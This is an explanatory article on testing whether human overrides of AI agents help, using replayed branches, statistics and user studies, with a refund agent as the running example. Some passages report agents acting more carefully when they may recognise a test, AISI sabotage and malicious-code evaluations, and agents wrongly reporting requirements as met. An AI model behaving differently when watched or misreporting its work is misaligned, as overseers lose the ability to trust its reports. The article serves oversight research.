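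1. Choose past tickets, both routine and unusual, and note what the live agent did. One useful measure is whether it looked up earlier refunds before paying.
2. Restore each ticket to an early step, in a copy whose software has already passed the replay-fidelity checks. Don't add an override. Let the simulator answer the agent's requests, and record the same choice.
3. Repeat the branches with different cues but the same facts. One version might use transaction numbers marked "TEST" and instant replies, and another might use realistic numbers and delays. Don't add a statement that the customer is real, because live tickets don't contain one and the agent might take it as a sign of a test.
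4. Report the difference between live and branch choices with a confidence interval, separately for routine and unusual tickets.

For example, suppose the engineers replay 200 tickets once each. The agent looked up earlier refunds in 120 of the live runs (60%) and does so in 144 of the branches (72%). For 40 tickets it looked them up only in the branch, and for 16 only in the live run. With *b* = 40, *c* = 16 and *n* = 200, the difference is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, or 12 percentage points. Its standard error is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*, or about 3.6 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 19 points.

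The agent is more careful in the branches, so it probably overpays more often in reality than they show. The operator should give less weight to a branch that ends well, but still treat an overpayment in a branch as a warning.

Now suppose the engineers use realistic transaction numbers and the difference falls to 2 points, with an interval from −4.5 to 8.5. The agent might still make the lookup 8 points more often in the branch, so this result doesn't show that it behaves the same in both settings. The engineers could narrow the interval by replaying more tickets, but opposite effects can still cancel out in the average, such as more care with large refunds and less with small ones. And if none of the tickets contains a planted instruction, the engineers can't tell from this result how the agent would respond to one.

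The same caution applies when a model never misbehaves. Opus 5.5 made no attempt to deliver malicious code in 300 runs of the AISI scenarios. If those runs were independent, the true rate in such scenarios could still be as high as 1%. The uncertainty is greater because the runs covered only 100 scenarios, three times each. The model may also have behaved well because it recognised the test. Two other Claude models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, made no spontaneous attempts to sabotage safety research in other tests, and UK AISI couldn't rule out this explanation there either.

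## Comparing the branches: how many runs, and against what

Suppose the copy is accurate and the agent behaves in it much as it does live. If the operator tries her override once and the customer gets the right amount, that doesn't show that the override helped.

Tiny differences can decide how a run ends. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in the first run and "Let me check" in the second. The agent in the first run searched a single file and later put its change in the wrong place, while the agent in the second searched the whole directory and solved the task. Nobody had intervened in either run. If an operator had made an irrelevant change at the start of the second run,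 she could easily have credited that change with the success.

### What a restart achieves by itself

Operators mostly replay runs that went wrong. Some of those runs were unlucky, and they tend to go better the second time whatever the operator changes. The size of this improvement varies widely between studies. Plain restarts repaired at most 6.9% of the failures that Luan and colleagues collected. In ReplayRCA, Canale and Soulis restored failed runs at a random step and repeated the agent's own action, and 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

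The placebo branch, which repeats the original action from the same snapshot, measures this for the specific case under review. Before the action takes effect, the placebo branch also forecasts what will happen if the operator approves it.

Canale and Soulis build their score, *causal repair*, on this comparison. Run *k* continuations of each branch. If *s* of them succeed after the override and *s*₀ succeed after the original action, the score is

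*s*/*k* − *s*₀/*k*,

in percentage points. A score of zero means that the override did no better than repeating the original action, and a negative score means that it did worse. The lookup in the refund case scores +80 points, from four good continuations in five against none in the placebo branch.

Subtracting the placebo result removes the effect of the restart and the agent's chance of recovering on its own, but not errors that both branches share, such as out-of-date payment records.

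### Eighty points from ten continuations

One of ReplayRCA's test cases resembles the shop's. An agent handled a complaint about late deliveries across several orders. It issued the refunds, emailed the customer and declared the task finished after 44 steps. An automatic check found only one fault, which was that the email was missing or incomplete. Thirteen models were then given the whole run and told that it had failed, but not why. Each proposed one replacement action at one step.

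Nine of them rewrote the email. For seven of these, all five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five in the placebo branch, a difference of +80 percentage points.

Ten continuations are very few, so the operator should know how uncertain this score is. The textbook 95% interval for a success rate is the observed rate *p* plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) and *n* is the number of runs. After five successes in five runs, the standard error is zero, so the interval wrongly suggests certainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for small samples. In their simulations, the textbook interval contained the true rate less often than it should even with 100 results.

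The Wilson interval is 57% to 100% for 5 of 5, and 4% to 62% for 1 of 5. The override may have made a difference even though these intervals overlap. Fisher's exact test checks this directly. It assumes that the override did nothing and that the six successes fell at random among the ten continuations. They would then split as unevenly as 5 to 1 in 12 of 252 arrangements, or 4.8%. So the override probably helped, but ten continuations are too few to tell by how much. An interval for the difference, calculated from the two Wilson intervals, is about 19 to 96 percentage points.

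The other models' attempts strengthen the case. Across all nine rewritten emails, 43 of 45 continuations succeeded. The emails differed, and all were compared with the same five placebo continuations, but it is hard to doubt that a better email repaired this run.

Gemini 3.8 Flash, a model from Google, made things worse by changing the last refund before the email from €2.66 to €12.26. None of its five continuations succeeded, while three of the five placebo continuations did, for a score of −60. A gap this large would arise by chance about 17% of the time, so the numbers alone are weak evidence of harm. The content of the branch is conclusive, however, because the check compares every refund to the cent, the original amounts had passed, and the agent had no tool for taking a refund back, so no continuation could succeed after the override.

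The two placebo branches also started one step apart. Repeating the faulty email led to success once in five tries, since the agent then had to notice the problem and write again. Repeating the refund, the step before the email, led to success three times, probably because the agent then wrote a new email. An operator who used the placebo result from a neighbouring step could badly misjudge what her override achieved.

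### Thirteen models and 62 failures

In OpsWorld, ReplayRCA's simulated back office, the agents use 15 tools to deal with late deliveries, product recalls and damaged goods. At the hardest level, some facts appear only in images, such as a handwritten delivery date or a QR code on a relabelled box.

Canale and Soulis wanted failures that the agents wouldn't avoid by luck. They kept a failed run only if the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task, and if repeating the run's first irreversible action led to success in at most one of five continuations. This left 62 failures, averaging 66 steps.

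xAI's Grok 4.7 scored highest, at +51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest of the 13, at +32.3. Repeating the original action at a random step had a raw success rate of 27.7%, but as expected, it scored close to zero (−0.6) once the researchers had subtracted its placebo.

The ranking of the models means little. There are 78 pairs among 13 models, so about four would differ significantly at the usual 5% level by chance. After Canale and Soulis corrected for this, no pair differed significantly. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, and when Haiku 5.5 ran at that setting, its score rose to +47.4.

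Knowing which failures a single action can repair is more useful. The average score across the models was +73.5 when the agent had left out both a refund and an email, but only +13.4 when the check found three or more kinds of fault. Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model.

An operator should also treat a model's diagnosis as one sample. When GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, diagnosed all 62 failures a second time, its average score fell only slightly, from +37.1 to +33.5. But it chose the same step both times for only 74% of the failures, and its score on a typical failure changed by 21 points.

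All the agents were small models, and one, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, produced 41 of the 62 failures. When the researchers tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, they got three systematic ones in 210 attempts, and none passed the placebo test. So nobody knows whether one action can repair a stronger agent's mistakes as often. OpsWorld is also deterministic (the same action in the same state always gives the same result), and the researchers could verify every restoration exactly. In a real shop, the payment service and the customer vary, and the restored copy may be wrong.

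### Preventing a failure while it happens

For the live test, five models supervised 87 runs, made up of the 62 failures and 25 runs that were heading for success. Every intervention, needed or not, carried a five-point penalty.

| Supervisor | Net score | Effect on failing runs | False alarms in 25 successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +29.1 | +45.5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +27.5 | +43.5 | 3 |
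| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +21.7 | +35.5 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +19.7 | +32.9 | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +18.1 | +30.6 | 3 |

The difference between the first two could easily be chance. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did well as a supervisor, although it had caused most of the failures as an agent. It ran with reasoning switched off as an agent and at the highest reasoning setting as a supervisor.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did better after the fact than live. When it knew that a run had failed and could see all of it, its overrides scored +45.2 on the 62 failures. As a live supervisor, it scored +30.6 on the same runs. The interval for this 14.6-point gap runs from 5 to 23 points. Sol tended to step in early and make the agent read something, leaving the later decision to the agent. None of the three other models that took both tests showed a clear gap. Explaining past failures well is therefore not enough reason to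 choose a model as a live supervisor.

False alarms did almost no damage in OpsWorld, because the agent usually completed the task anyway. But 71% of the runs in this test were heading for failure, and the share should be far lower in normal operation. Suppose 20 of 1,000 tickets are heading for failure, and an interruption does a twentieth as much harm as a failure, as in the benchmark. At the rates in the table, Gemini would prevent about 9 failures and interrupt 97 tickets, which does as much harm as 5 failures. GPT-6 Luna would prevent about 7 and interrupt 334, which does as much harm as nearly 17. Even Gemini's benefit is uncertain, because two false alarms in 25 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 2% to 25%. At 25%, the harm from its interruptions would outweigh the failures it prevented.

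### How many continuations

The number of continuations needed depends mostly on how large a difference the operator wants to detect. These are the usual figures for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the 5% significance level:

| True success rates of the two branches | Continuations of each branch |
|---|---|
| 20% and 80% | 10 |
| 50% and 80% | 39 |
| 80% and 90% | 199 |
| 50% and 60% | 388 |

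With five continuations per branch, she can detect only very large effects, such as the one in the refund case. If an override raises the success rate from 80% to 90%, she will almost certainly miss it.

Published figures for coding agents vary just as widely. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that detecting a particular model upgrade takes about 21 runs of each version, while telling apart different agents that use the same model takes between 39 and 113. The paper also distinguishes choosing from ranking, which helps an operator who is short of time, because she only has to pick an acceptable action, not rank them all. If two overrides are so similar that she would need 388 continuations of each to tell them apart, she loses little by taking either.

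A benchmark needs fewer continuations per branch than the operator does, because it averages over many failures. When Canale and Soulis recalculated their scores with one continuation per branch instead of five, a model's average over the 62 failures changed by only 3.2 points. To detect a 10-point difference between two models, they would need about 84 failures rather than more continuations of each. The operator is reviewing a single refund, so she can make her estimate more precise only by running more continuations.

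She should fix their number beforehand. If she keeps adding continuations until the override looks better, it sooner or later will.

### When nothing goes wrong

An operator often wants to know that something won't happen, for example that the agent won't send one customer's address to another. Suppose she runs five continuations and the agent never does this.

If the true chance of this harm is *π* per run, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *π*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate still compatible with seeing no harm, at 95% confidence, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, recommend this formula for small medical trials in which no side effects appear. For larger samples, 3/*n* is a good approximation. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains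 that drug regulators also use this "rule of three" to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in a trial.

| Runs without harm | Highest compatible rate | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

So five clean continuations do not rule out a harm that occurs in almost half of all runs, and ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 clean continuations. Even 1% may be too much, since it would mean about five incidents a month if the shop's agent handles 500 refunds in that time.

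For rarer harms, adding more runs soon becomes impractical. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if a harm occurs either once in 1,000 runs or once in 2,000, 520 clean tests lower the odds of the higher rate to only 0.77 times what they were. Kaur's remedy is a test that separates safe agents from unsafe ones more sharply. If a test triggers the harm in 90% of runs with an unsafe agent and 10% with a safe one, a single clean run is as strong evidence as about 4,400 clean ordinary runs. These numbers are illustrative, but the principle applies to branches. If the shop is worried about planted instructions, a few branches that contain one give it more evidence than hundreds of ordinary tickets. A test that causes trouble for safe and unsafe agents equally often can't distinguish between them, however often it does so.

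What a clean record shows also depends on how many attempts someone will have later, and on how far back a failed attempt sends them. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates this for harms that take several steps. In the shop, a fraudster might have to get past four checks in a row. Testers start ten runs just before each check, and the agent stops the fraudster in all 40. If each failure sends the fraudster back to the beginning, the record supports the claim, at 97.5% confidence, that the whole fraud has at most a 1% chance of succeeding within 169 attempts at individual checks. If the fraudster can instead resume from the last check passed, the record supports that claim for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that no check is easier to pass in real use than it was in the test.

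All these bounds assume that the runs are independent and that the simulator can produce the harm. If the dummy email service cannot deliver anything to the wrong person, 300 clean continuations are no better evidence than five that the real system won't misdeliver an email.

### The luckiest of ten

Trying many overrides also tends to make the best one look better than it is. Suppose the operator tests ten overrides with five continuations each, and every override has a true success rate of 50%. The chance that a given override succeeds in all five is (1/2)⁵, or 3%. The chance that at least one of the ten does is 1 − (31/32)¹⁰, or 27%. On average, the best of the ten will succeed in 4.1 of its five continuations, an apparent success rate of 83% rather than the true 50%.

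The same thing happens whenever someone picks a winner and then quotes the score that made it win. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against choosing the best run after looking at the results. The effect also appears in ReplayRCA, where taking the most successful of the 13 models' overrides for each failure would make 72.3% of continuations succeed. Canale and Soulis present this as a perfect choice among the models they ran, but they use the same five continuations to pick each winner and to score it, so fresh runs would probably give a lower figure.

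To correct for this, the operator only needs to run the winning override a few more times with new random draws and count only the new results. An override that truly succeeds half the time has a 3% chance of scoring 5 of 5 again. If it now scores 3 of 5, her estimate should be 3 of 5. Adding the first round to get 8 of 10 would bring back part of the luck that helped it win.

With 70 continuations, she might run each of the ten overrides five times, then use the remaining 20 for ten fresh runs of the winner and ten of its placebo. If the winner combines several changes, these runs show only that the combination works. Dividing the credit among the changes requires more branches and a method such as the Shapley value.

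### The same luck in both branches

Much of the difference between two branches comes from chance events after the override. For example, the simulated customer may be patient in one branch, while the payment service fails in the other. The operator needs fewer runs to compare the branches if both use the same random draws, a technique statisticians call *common random numbers*.

For example, suppose the override's true success rate is 60% and the placebo's is 50%. With independent luck, the two outcomes in a pair of continuations differ half the time, mostly for reasons unrelated to the override. In the ideal case of shared luck, the override succeeds whenever the placebo does, plus in another 10% of pairs, so the outcomes differ only in that 10%. The variance of the difference drops from 0.49 to 0.09, so she needs less than a fifth as many pairs for the same precision.

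If both outcomes have the same variance *σ*² and a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of their difference is 2*σ*²(1 − *ρ*). A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the number of pairs needed for a given precision, compared with uncorrelated outcomes.

Two branches of a language model share luck when they use the same random numbers to pick tokens. One way to pick a token is to add a random number to the logarithm of each candidate's probability and choose the candidate with the highest total. If the random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, each token is chosen exactly as often as its probability requires. When the other branch reuses the same numbers and its probabilities have hardly changed, it usually picks the same token.

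In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) used this method to compare pairs of models on standard tests. They needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions when the models were closely related, but found essentially no savings in samples when the models were very different.

Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Same Luck, Different Choice*, applied shared luck to branches. They train agents that answer questions by searching a fixed collection of documents, and they replay a run with one decision changed to see whether that decision helped. To check the method, they estimated the true effect of 1,036 decisions from 128 runs each. Among decisions with an effect of at least five points, branches with independent luck gave the wrong direction of effect for 21.7%, and branches with shared luck for 6.9%.

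Corresponding tokens in the branches need to get the same random numbers. With a simple shared seed, a longer sentence in one branch shifts the numbers for every later token. Surio and colleagues avoid this by tying each random number to a turn, a line and a position in that line, so that the numbers match again at the next line. The average correlation between outcomes was 0.57 with this method and 0.29 with one seed per run.

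The benefit shrinks as the branches diverge. The correlation was 0.72 for decisions with almost no effect and 0.21 for those with an effect above 40 points. It also fell, to 0.36, when the researchers replaced 30% of the search results at random, and it is lower in long continuations, where differences build up. The loss matters less for large effects, because they need few runs anyway. When the random draws no longer match across branches, the estimate is less precise but still correct on average.

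In the refund case, the lookup adds a step and puts new text into the agent's history, so using the same random numbers in both branches could at best modestly reduce the number of runs the shop needs. Doing this for the model's output requires control over how the model picks its tokens, which a hosted model usually doesn't offer. The shop can still give both branches the same simulated payment failures and the same customer. Each new pair of branches needs new random numbers, because five pairs that reuse the same ones only repeat a single comparison.

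### Average and worst case

Even with precise estimates, the operator has to decide which property of a branch matters to her. Bjarnason and colleagues report that one coding agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. With five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once, but only 15.5% all five times. If every task had been equally hard, the last two figures would have been about 88% and 0.5%. The average therefore combines some tasks that the agent nearly always solves with others that it nearly always fails. This makes the agent's average over past tickets a poor forecast for an unusual one, so the operator has to run the agent on that ticket.

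The figure she needs depends on what she will commit. If she reads the continuations and commits the changes from a good one, she needs only one success. If she commits the override and lets the live agent continue, she gets one new continuation, which may be bad. If she turns the override into a rule for hundreds of refunds, she will get the whole range of outcomes.

The lookup still led to a €50 overpayment in one continuation of five. At that rate it costs the shop an average of €10 per ticket. If handing the ticket to a colleague always avoids the mistake but takes €12 worth of time, the lookup is slightly cheaper on average, though in the worst case it costs €50. For sums like these the average is the better guide, because the shop handles so many refunds that good and bad luck even out.

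That reasoning fails when a single bad outcome is too large to absorb, or when money can't make up for it. Suppose an override has a 2% chance of causing a €5,000 loss. This adds €100 to its average cost, but 90% of the time none of five continuations will include the loss, and the override will look free of risk. The worst of five observed outcomes also may not be the worst possible, since five continuations have only a 41% chance of including one from the worst tenth.

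It makes sense to rule out unacceptable overrides before comparing average costs. Before looking at any branch, the shop lists the outcomes it wants to avoid and the highest rate it would tolerate for each. The operator then rejects every override that exceeds any of these limits and compares only the rest. If a limit is so low that she can't run enough continuations to check it, she can prevent the agent from causing the harm, for instance by capping the refund at €134 or requiring another approval before any email leaves the shop.

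## Showing the alternatives to a person

The operator now has ten continuations of the refund, five from each branch. Each may contain a dozen messages, and the deciding fact could be a single line in the payment records. She won't read everything while a customer is waiting.

Researchers have tested in several ways whether people understand or correct an agent better when they can see or run alternatives. Participants usually liked having the alternatives but often got no better at finding or fixing the agent's mistakes.

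### Rewinding the agents by hand

AGDebugger lets developers rewind a team of agents and edit the messages that the agents send each other. As Epperson, Fourney and colleagues explain in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), it works like this:

1. Before an agent processes a message, AGDebugger saves a snapshot of the agents' states.
2. The developer picks an earlier message and either edits it or leaves it unchanged.
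3. AGDebugger restores the snapshot from that point and opens a new session, which shares all earlier messages with the old one.
4. It puts the chosen message back in the queue, and the agents continue from there.

AGDebugger's overview shows each session as a column of coloured blocks, one per message, and every fork adds a column. It marks the reset with a dash and fades the messages that both sessions share, so the developer can see where they diverge, for instance because a different agent takes over. For tasks with a known answer, a tick or a cross shows whether the session reached that answer.

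The restoration is only approximate. For the web-browsing agent, the snapshot mainly contains the page's address and scroll position. It leaves out programs running in the page and data stored on the website's servers. Epperson and colleagues consider this good enough because the agent looks at the page again before it continues. That is probably true for looking up baseball statistics, one of their test tasks. But if the shop's agent had half completed a refund form, it might return to an empty one. The paper reports no measurement of how closely restored runs follow the originals.

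Fourteen people at Microsoft, all with experience of language models, tried the tool. In the first part of the test, six of them looked for mistakes in two failed runs of 71 and 90 messages, with 15 minutes for each. They used the full tool for one run and a version without resets or the overview for the other. With the full tool, they spent about 10 minutes reading before their first edit. They described the errors equally well with both versions, although five of the six preferred the full one.

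The other eight received a list of the errors and had 30 minutes to steer one of the runs to the right answer. They made 24 edits, 14 of which made an instruction more specific, for example by telling the browsing agent to sort a table before reading it. Only two people got the right answer, but the group still rated the ability to reset 4.9 out of 5 on average.

Nobody in this part worked without resets, so the test doesn't show whether resetting helped. The two successes in eight might have come from plain restarts. Participants were often unsure whether an edit had made a difference, because the agents could have acted differently anyway. They could have checked by resetting without an edit, in effect a placebo branch, and running both versions several times. Epperson and colleagues recommend repeating an edit for this reason.

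Both successful participants had edited messages near the beginning of the run. After a late edit, the history still contained many messages pointing towards the old approach, and the agents tended to continue with it. Some participants also gave the browsing agent reasonable instructions it couldn't follow, such as visiting three websites before replying, because it could handle only one step at a time. The shop's operator would need to know such limits before writing an override.

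### Letting a program choose the alternatives

Reading took up most of the participants' time with AGDebugger. A program could save some of that time by running alternatives in advance and showing only the most informative ones. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, tested this with an agent that drives a simulated car on a busy motorway. Their method, COViz, has five steps:

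1. At each decision, save the state and note which action the agent prefers.
2. Force the agent's second choice instead, then let it drive as usual. Record seven steps in total.
3. Restore the saved state and continue with the preferred action.
4. Pair each alternative with what the agent actually did over the same period.
5. Rank the pairs by how much their endings differ, and show the top four that don't overlap too much.

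The ranking uses the agent's own estimate *V* of the reward it can still expect from a given state. If the real drive ends in state *p* and the alternative in state *q*, the importance of the decision is |*V*(*p*) − *V*(*q*)|. In the video, a red rectangle splits off from the green car to show where the car would have gone.

The researchers trained three agents that were rewarded differently for high speed, lane changes and driving in the right-hand lane. Participants had to work out each agent's priorities, for example whether it favored speed over changing lanes. In the first experiment, 115 people recruited online each saw one of four displays. On average, participants answered 31% of questions correctly with ordinary clips of the agent driving, 42% with COViz, and 45% with bar charts that broke down the agent's expected reward for each action. Those who saw both COViz and the bar charts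 answered 64% correctly, significantly more than any other group.

Amitai and colleagues describe COViz and the bar charts as better than guessing, but the lower scores are less impressive than they look, because the study's sample question offers two answers and guessing would get half of such questions right. It is safer to conclude that the combination helped. This makes sense, because the video shows what the other action would have led to, and the bars show why the agent didn't choose it.

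In a second experiment, 49 people used all three of the new displays and scored 0.40, 0.48 and 0.63, with the highest score on the combination. Yet 53% ranked the combination last, and one participant called it too confusing, while 57% ranked COViz first. Participants always used the combination last, so practice may have raised its score, but practice can't explain the result of the first experiment, where each person saw only one display. The shop therefore shouldn't choose a display based on which one its operators prefer.

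COViz forces only one action, so the car could often steer back to its original course. When the researchers tried choosing moments by how strongly the agent preferred one action over another, the paired drives were almost identical, so they rank pairs by how the drives end.

*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) avoids the problem by changing several actions. The program takes the last five actions before a crash and searches for a different sequence that avoids it while the other cars behave as they did. It creates many variations, keeps the best, combines and alters them, and repeats this several times. It selects for sequences with few, small and recent changes that would also work if the other drivers behaved differently. It found at least one such sequence for 89% of 247 crashes.

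These alternatives didn't help people much. Sixty participants studied ten crashes. Half saw the alternative actions, and the other half saw only which of the original actions to change. Everyone then diagnosed nine new crashes without any explanation. The group that had seen alternatives found the action to change in 42.6% of cases, compared with 42.2% in the other group. They chose a replacement that would have prevented the crash in 17.0% of cases, compared with 18.5%. Even so, the people who had seen alternatives rated their explanations as more useful and were more confident that they understood the agent.

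That result is evidence against training operators with a few worked examples. It is weaker evidence against showing branches at an approval point, because participants had no alternatives in front of them when they answered. An operator who is shown branches can see what happens with the refund she is reviewing, so she doesn't have to apply what she learned from another customer's.

An experiment closer to her situation had a more encouraging result. In *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026), 48 people judged data analyses by an AI agent. Analysts can often defend several ways of treating the same data, such as leaving out different unusual values, and the choice can change the result. Participants gave their view on a question, saw either one analysis with an extreme result or several with different results, and then gave their view again.

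The researchers measured how strongly people followed the extreme result with the *weight of advice*:

(new estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If someone first guesses 10, sees a result of 30 and changes the guess to 25, the weight given to the result is 15/20, or 0.75. When participants saw several analyses, they relied less on the extreme one and ended up closer to the middle of the range. They rarely thought of specific alternatives on their own. Seeing several analyses took more mental effort, although part of the extra effort was the kind that helps understanding.

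The questions had no single right answer, so the experiment shows that alternatives protect people from being misled by one path, but not that they make answers more accurate. An overpayment is more clearly an error, but the operator who sees only the €134 is in a similar position to people shown only one path.

### Clearer screens and false confidence

Even a well-chosen alternative doesn't help an operator who misreads it. Experiments on how people review finished runs give some idea of how likely such misreading is.

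Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, the system for supervising browsing agents. In the first, participants used the system unmodified. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common error, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Only three of the participants noticed.

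The second study compared three summaries of a finished run: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist. The checklist showed which requirements the agent had met and which assumptions it had made, for instance that the family wouldn't bring guests. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this in 39% of cases with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. Each design came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. But people who missed an error often said the agent's steps had seemed reasonable, and the flowchart showed little except the steps.

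The third study tested a screen that combined the checklist with the full record of the run. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, depending on whether the agent had met it, its status was unknown, or something contradicted it. Clicking on a mark highlighted the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four results with this screen and four with the ordinary one:

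| | Ordinary screen | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Time when they recognised an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With so few people, the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The time saving of 0.65 standard deviations is also uncertain, since its 95% interval runs from 1.54 standard deviations faster to 0.12 slower. False confidence increased by 0.85 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88, which barely excludes zero.

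The ticks may explain some of that confidence. The researchers added them by hand, based on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a green tick. The shop could easily make the same mistake. If the agent ends a branch by reporting that it paid the correct amount, and the operator's screen turns that report into a tick, an overpayment will look like a success.

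Even an independent check can mislead people if it tests the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with an agent that wrote the code. In two tasks, the code was correct. In two others, it had a defect that made an automatic check fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the last two, it had a silent defect that the check didn't catch. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

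One of the silent defects resembles the shop's problem. The program had to calculate what a customer owed, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants could submit usable solutions for 71 tasks with silent defects. This is how far they got:

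| What the participant did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked more than the study required | 65 |
| Tested something that could go wrong in this particular task | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Understood the evidence | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed another two defects without such a targeted test, bringing the total to 28, or 39%. Most of the failures therefore came after people had done extra checking. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed or failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better sign of success than confidence, averaging 10.8 minutes on the tasks they got right and 5.8 on the others.

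Halfway through, participants learned how well their first three solutions had worked. They fixed 28% of silent defects before this and 51% afterwards. More of their checks tested the right thing, though they didn't check more often. Practice may account for some of the improvement, but the result still suggests that the shop should tell its operators how the refunds they approved turned out.

A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, though not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it needs confirming. If it holds, seeing one bad refund may not help an operator at an approval point catch the next, because dozens of harmless ones may come in between.

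In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they sometimes treat test results as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct.

### Nobody has tested previews against plain approval

No published experiment appears to have compared showing people simulated futures with giving them a plain approval prompt for a language-model agent's actions. He and Lim argue for such previews but did not test them on users. COViz, ACTER and *Agentic Path Maps* showed people alternatives to what an agent had already done. The air traffic controllers in the SESAR tests used "what-if" tools to try out their own clearances, not to approve an agent's.

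The closest experiment is *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), in which 80 volunteers approved or denied an agent's actions using one of four screens. The fullest screen organised the existing evidence around its consequences but did not simulate new events.

Almost all the students in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) were unhappy when an agent sent an email without showing it to them first, although some didn't want it to interrupt a search for files. They wanted to see the email, and showing it is much easier than forecasting its effects. The paper also warns that previewing every step of a longer task may not be feasible, because later actions depend on earlier results.

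The shop could run the missing experiment on past tickets. It would assign operators at random to one of three screens:

- the bare prompt, with the order number and the €134
- the prompt plus the customer's payment records
- the prompt, the records and the simulated branches

The screen with the records is essential to the comparison because a list of payments would reveal the earlier €50 refund just as simulation does, and it takes much less work to produce. If operators do equally well with the list, the shop doesn't need simulated branches for this kind of refund.

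Most tickets in the test should be harmless, as they are in normal work. The simulation should be wrong in some of the others, because otherwise an operator who believes every branch would get a perfect score. The shop should count the overpayments that operators let through, the correct refunds they refuse and the time they take. It should also ask how sure they are, to learn whether the branches make them more accurate or only more confident.

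### What to put on the operator's screen

Until someone runs such a test, designers have to work from small studies of other tasks. For the refund, these suggest a screen like this:

| | Pay €134 now | List earlier refunds first |
|---|---|---|
| **Customer's total (limit €134)** | €184 in 5 of 5 runs | €134 in 4 of 5 runs, €184 in 1 of 5 |
| **Plausible rate of overpayment** | 57–100% | 4–62% |
| **First difference** | Agent never opens the payment records | Agent finds a €50 refund from three weeks ago |
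| **Evidence** | Payment record, copied at 10:42 | Same record, and step 5 of the run |
| **Not tested** | A real customer's reply | A real customer's reply |

The top row shows the difference that should decide whether to override. The total shows that the customer gets exactly what the policy allows, whereas the new payments alone, €134 and €84, could make the override look like shortchanging the customer. The row on the first difference explains how the agent reached its result, much as the bar charts explained the videos in COViz. The operator doesn't need to see the steps that both branches share, which AGDebugger fades for the same reason.

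The program should rank differences by the shop's own list of outcomes to avoid, so that the agent doesn't decide which ones matter. COViz ranks alternatives by the reward the agent expects, which suits its purpose of explaining the agent's preferences. But if the shop's agent gives no weight to earlier refunds, such a ranking could put the double payment at the bottom. The program should also calculate the differences from the database, not from the agent's closing message.

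*Agentic Path Maps* offers a little guidance on the number of branches. Showing nine analyses instead of three brought no clear further benefit, and participants reported slightly more useful mental effort with three. It makes sense to start with two or three branches, one of which should always be the placebo. A third is worth adding only if it leads to a different outcome, such as a voucher. All continuations of a branch can share one column, as long as the screen doesn't hide the rare bad ones in an average.

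None of these experiments compared ways of showing uncertainty, but one participant in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* complained that a check mark made the system look 100% confident. AGDebugger's ticks and crosses have the same weakness, since each stands for a single run that might have ended differently. "4 of 5" represents the uncertainty more accurately, and the range below it shows the operator how little five runs can establish.

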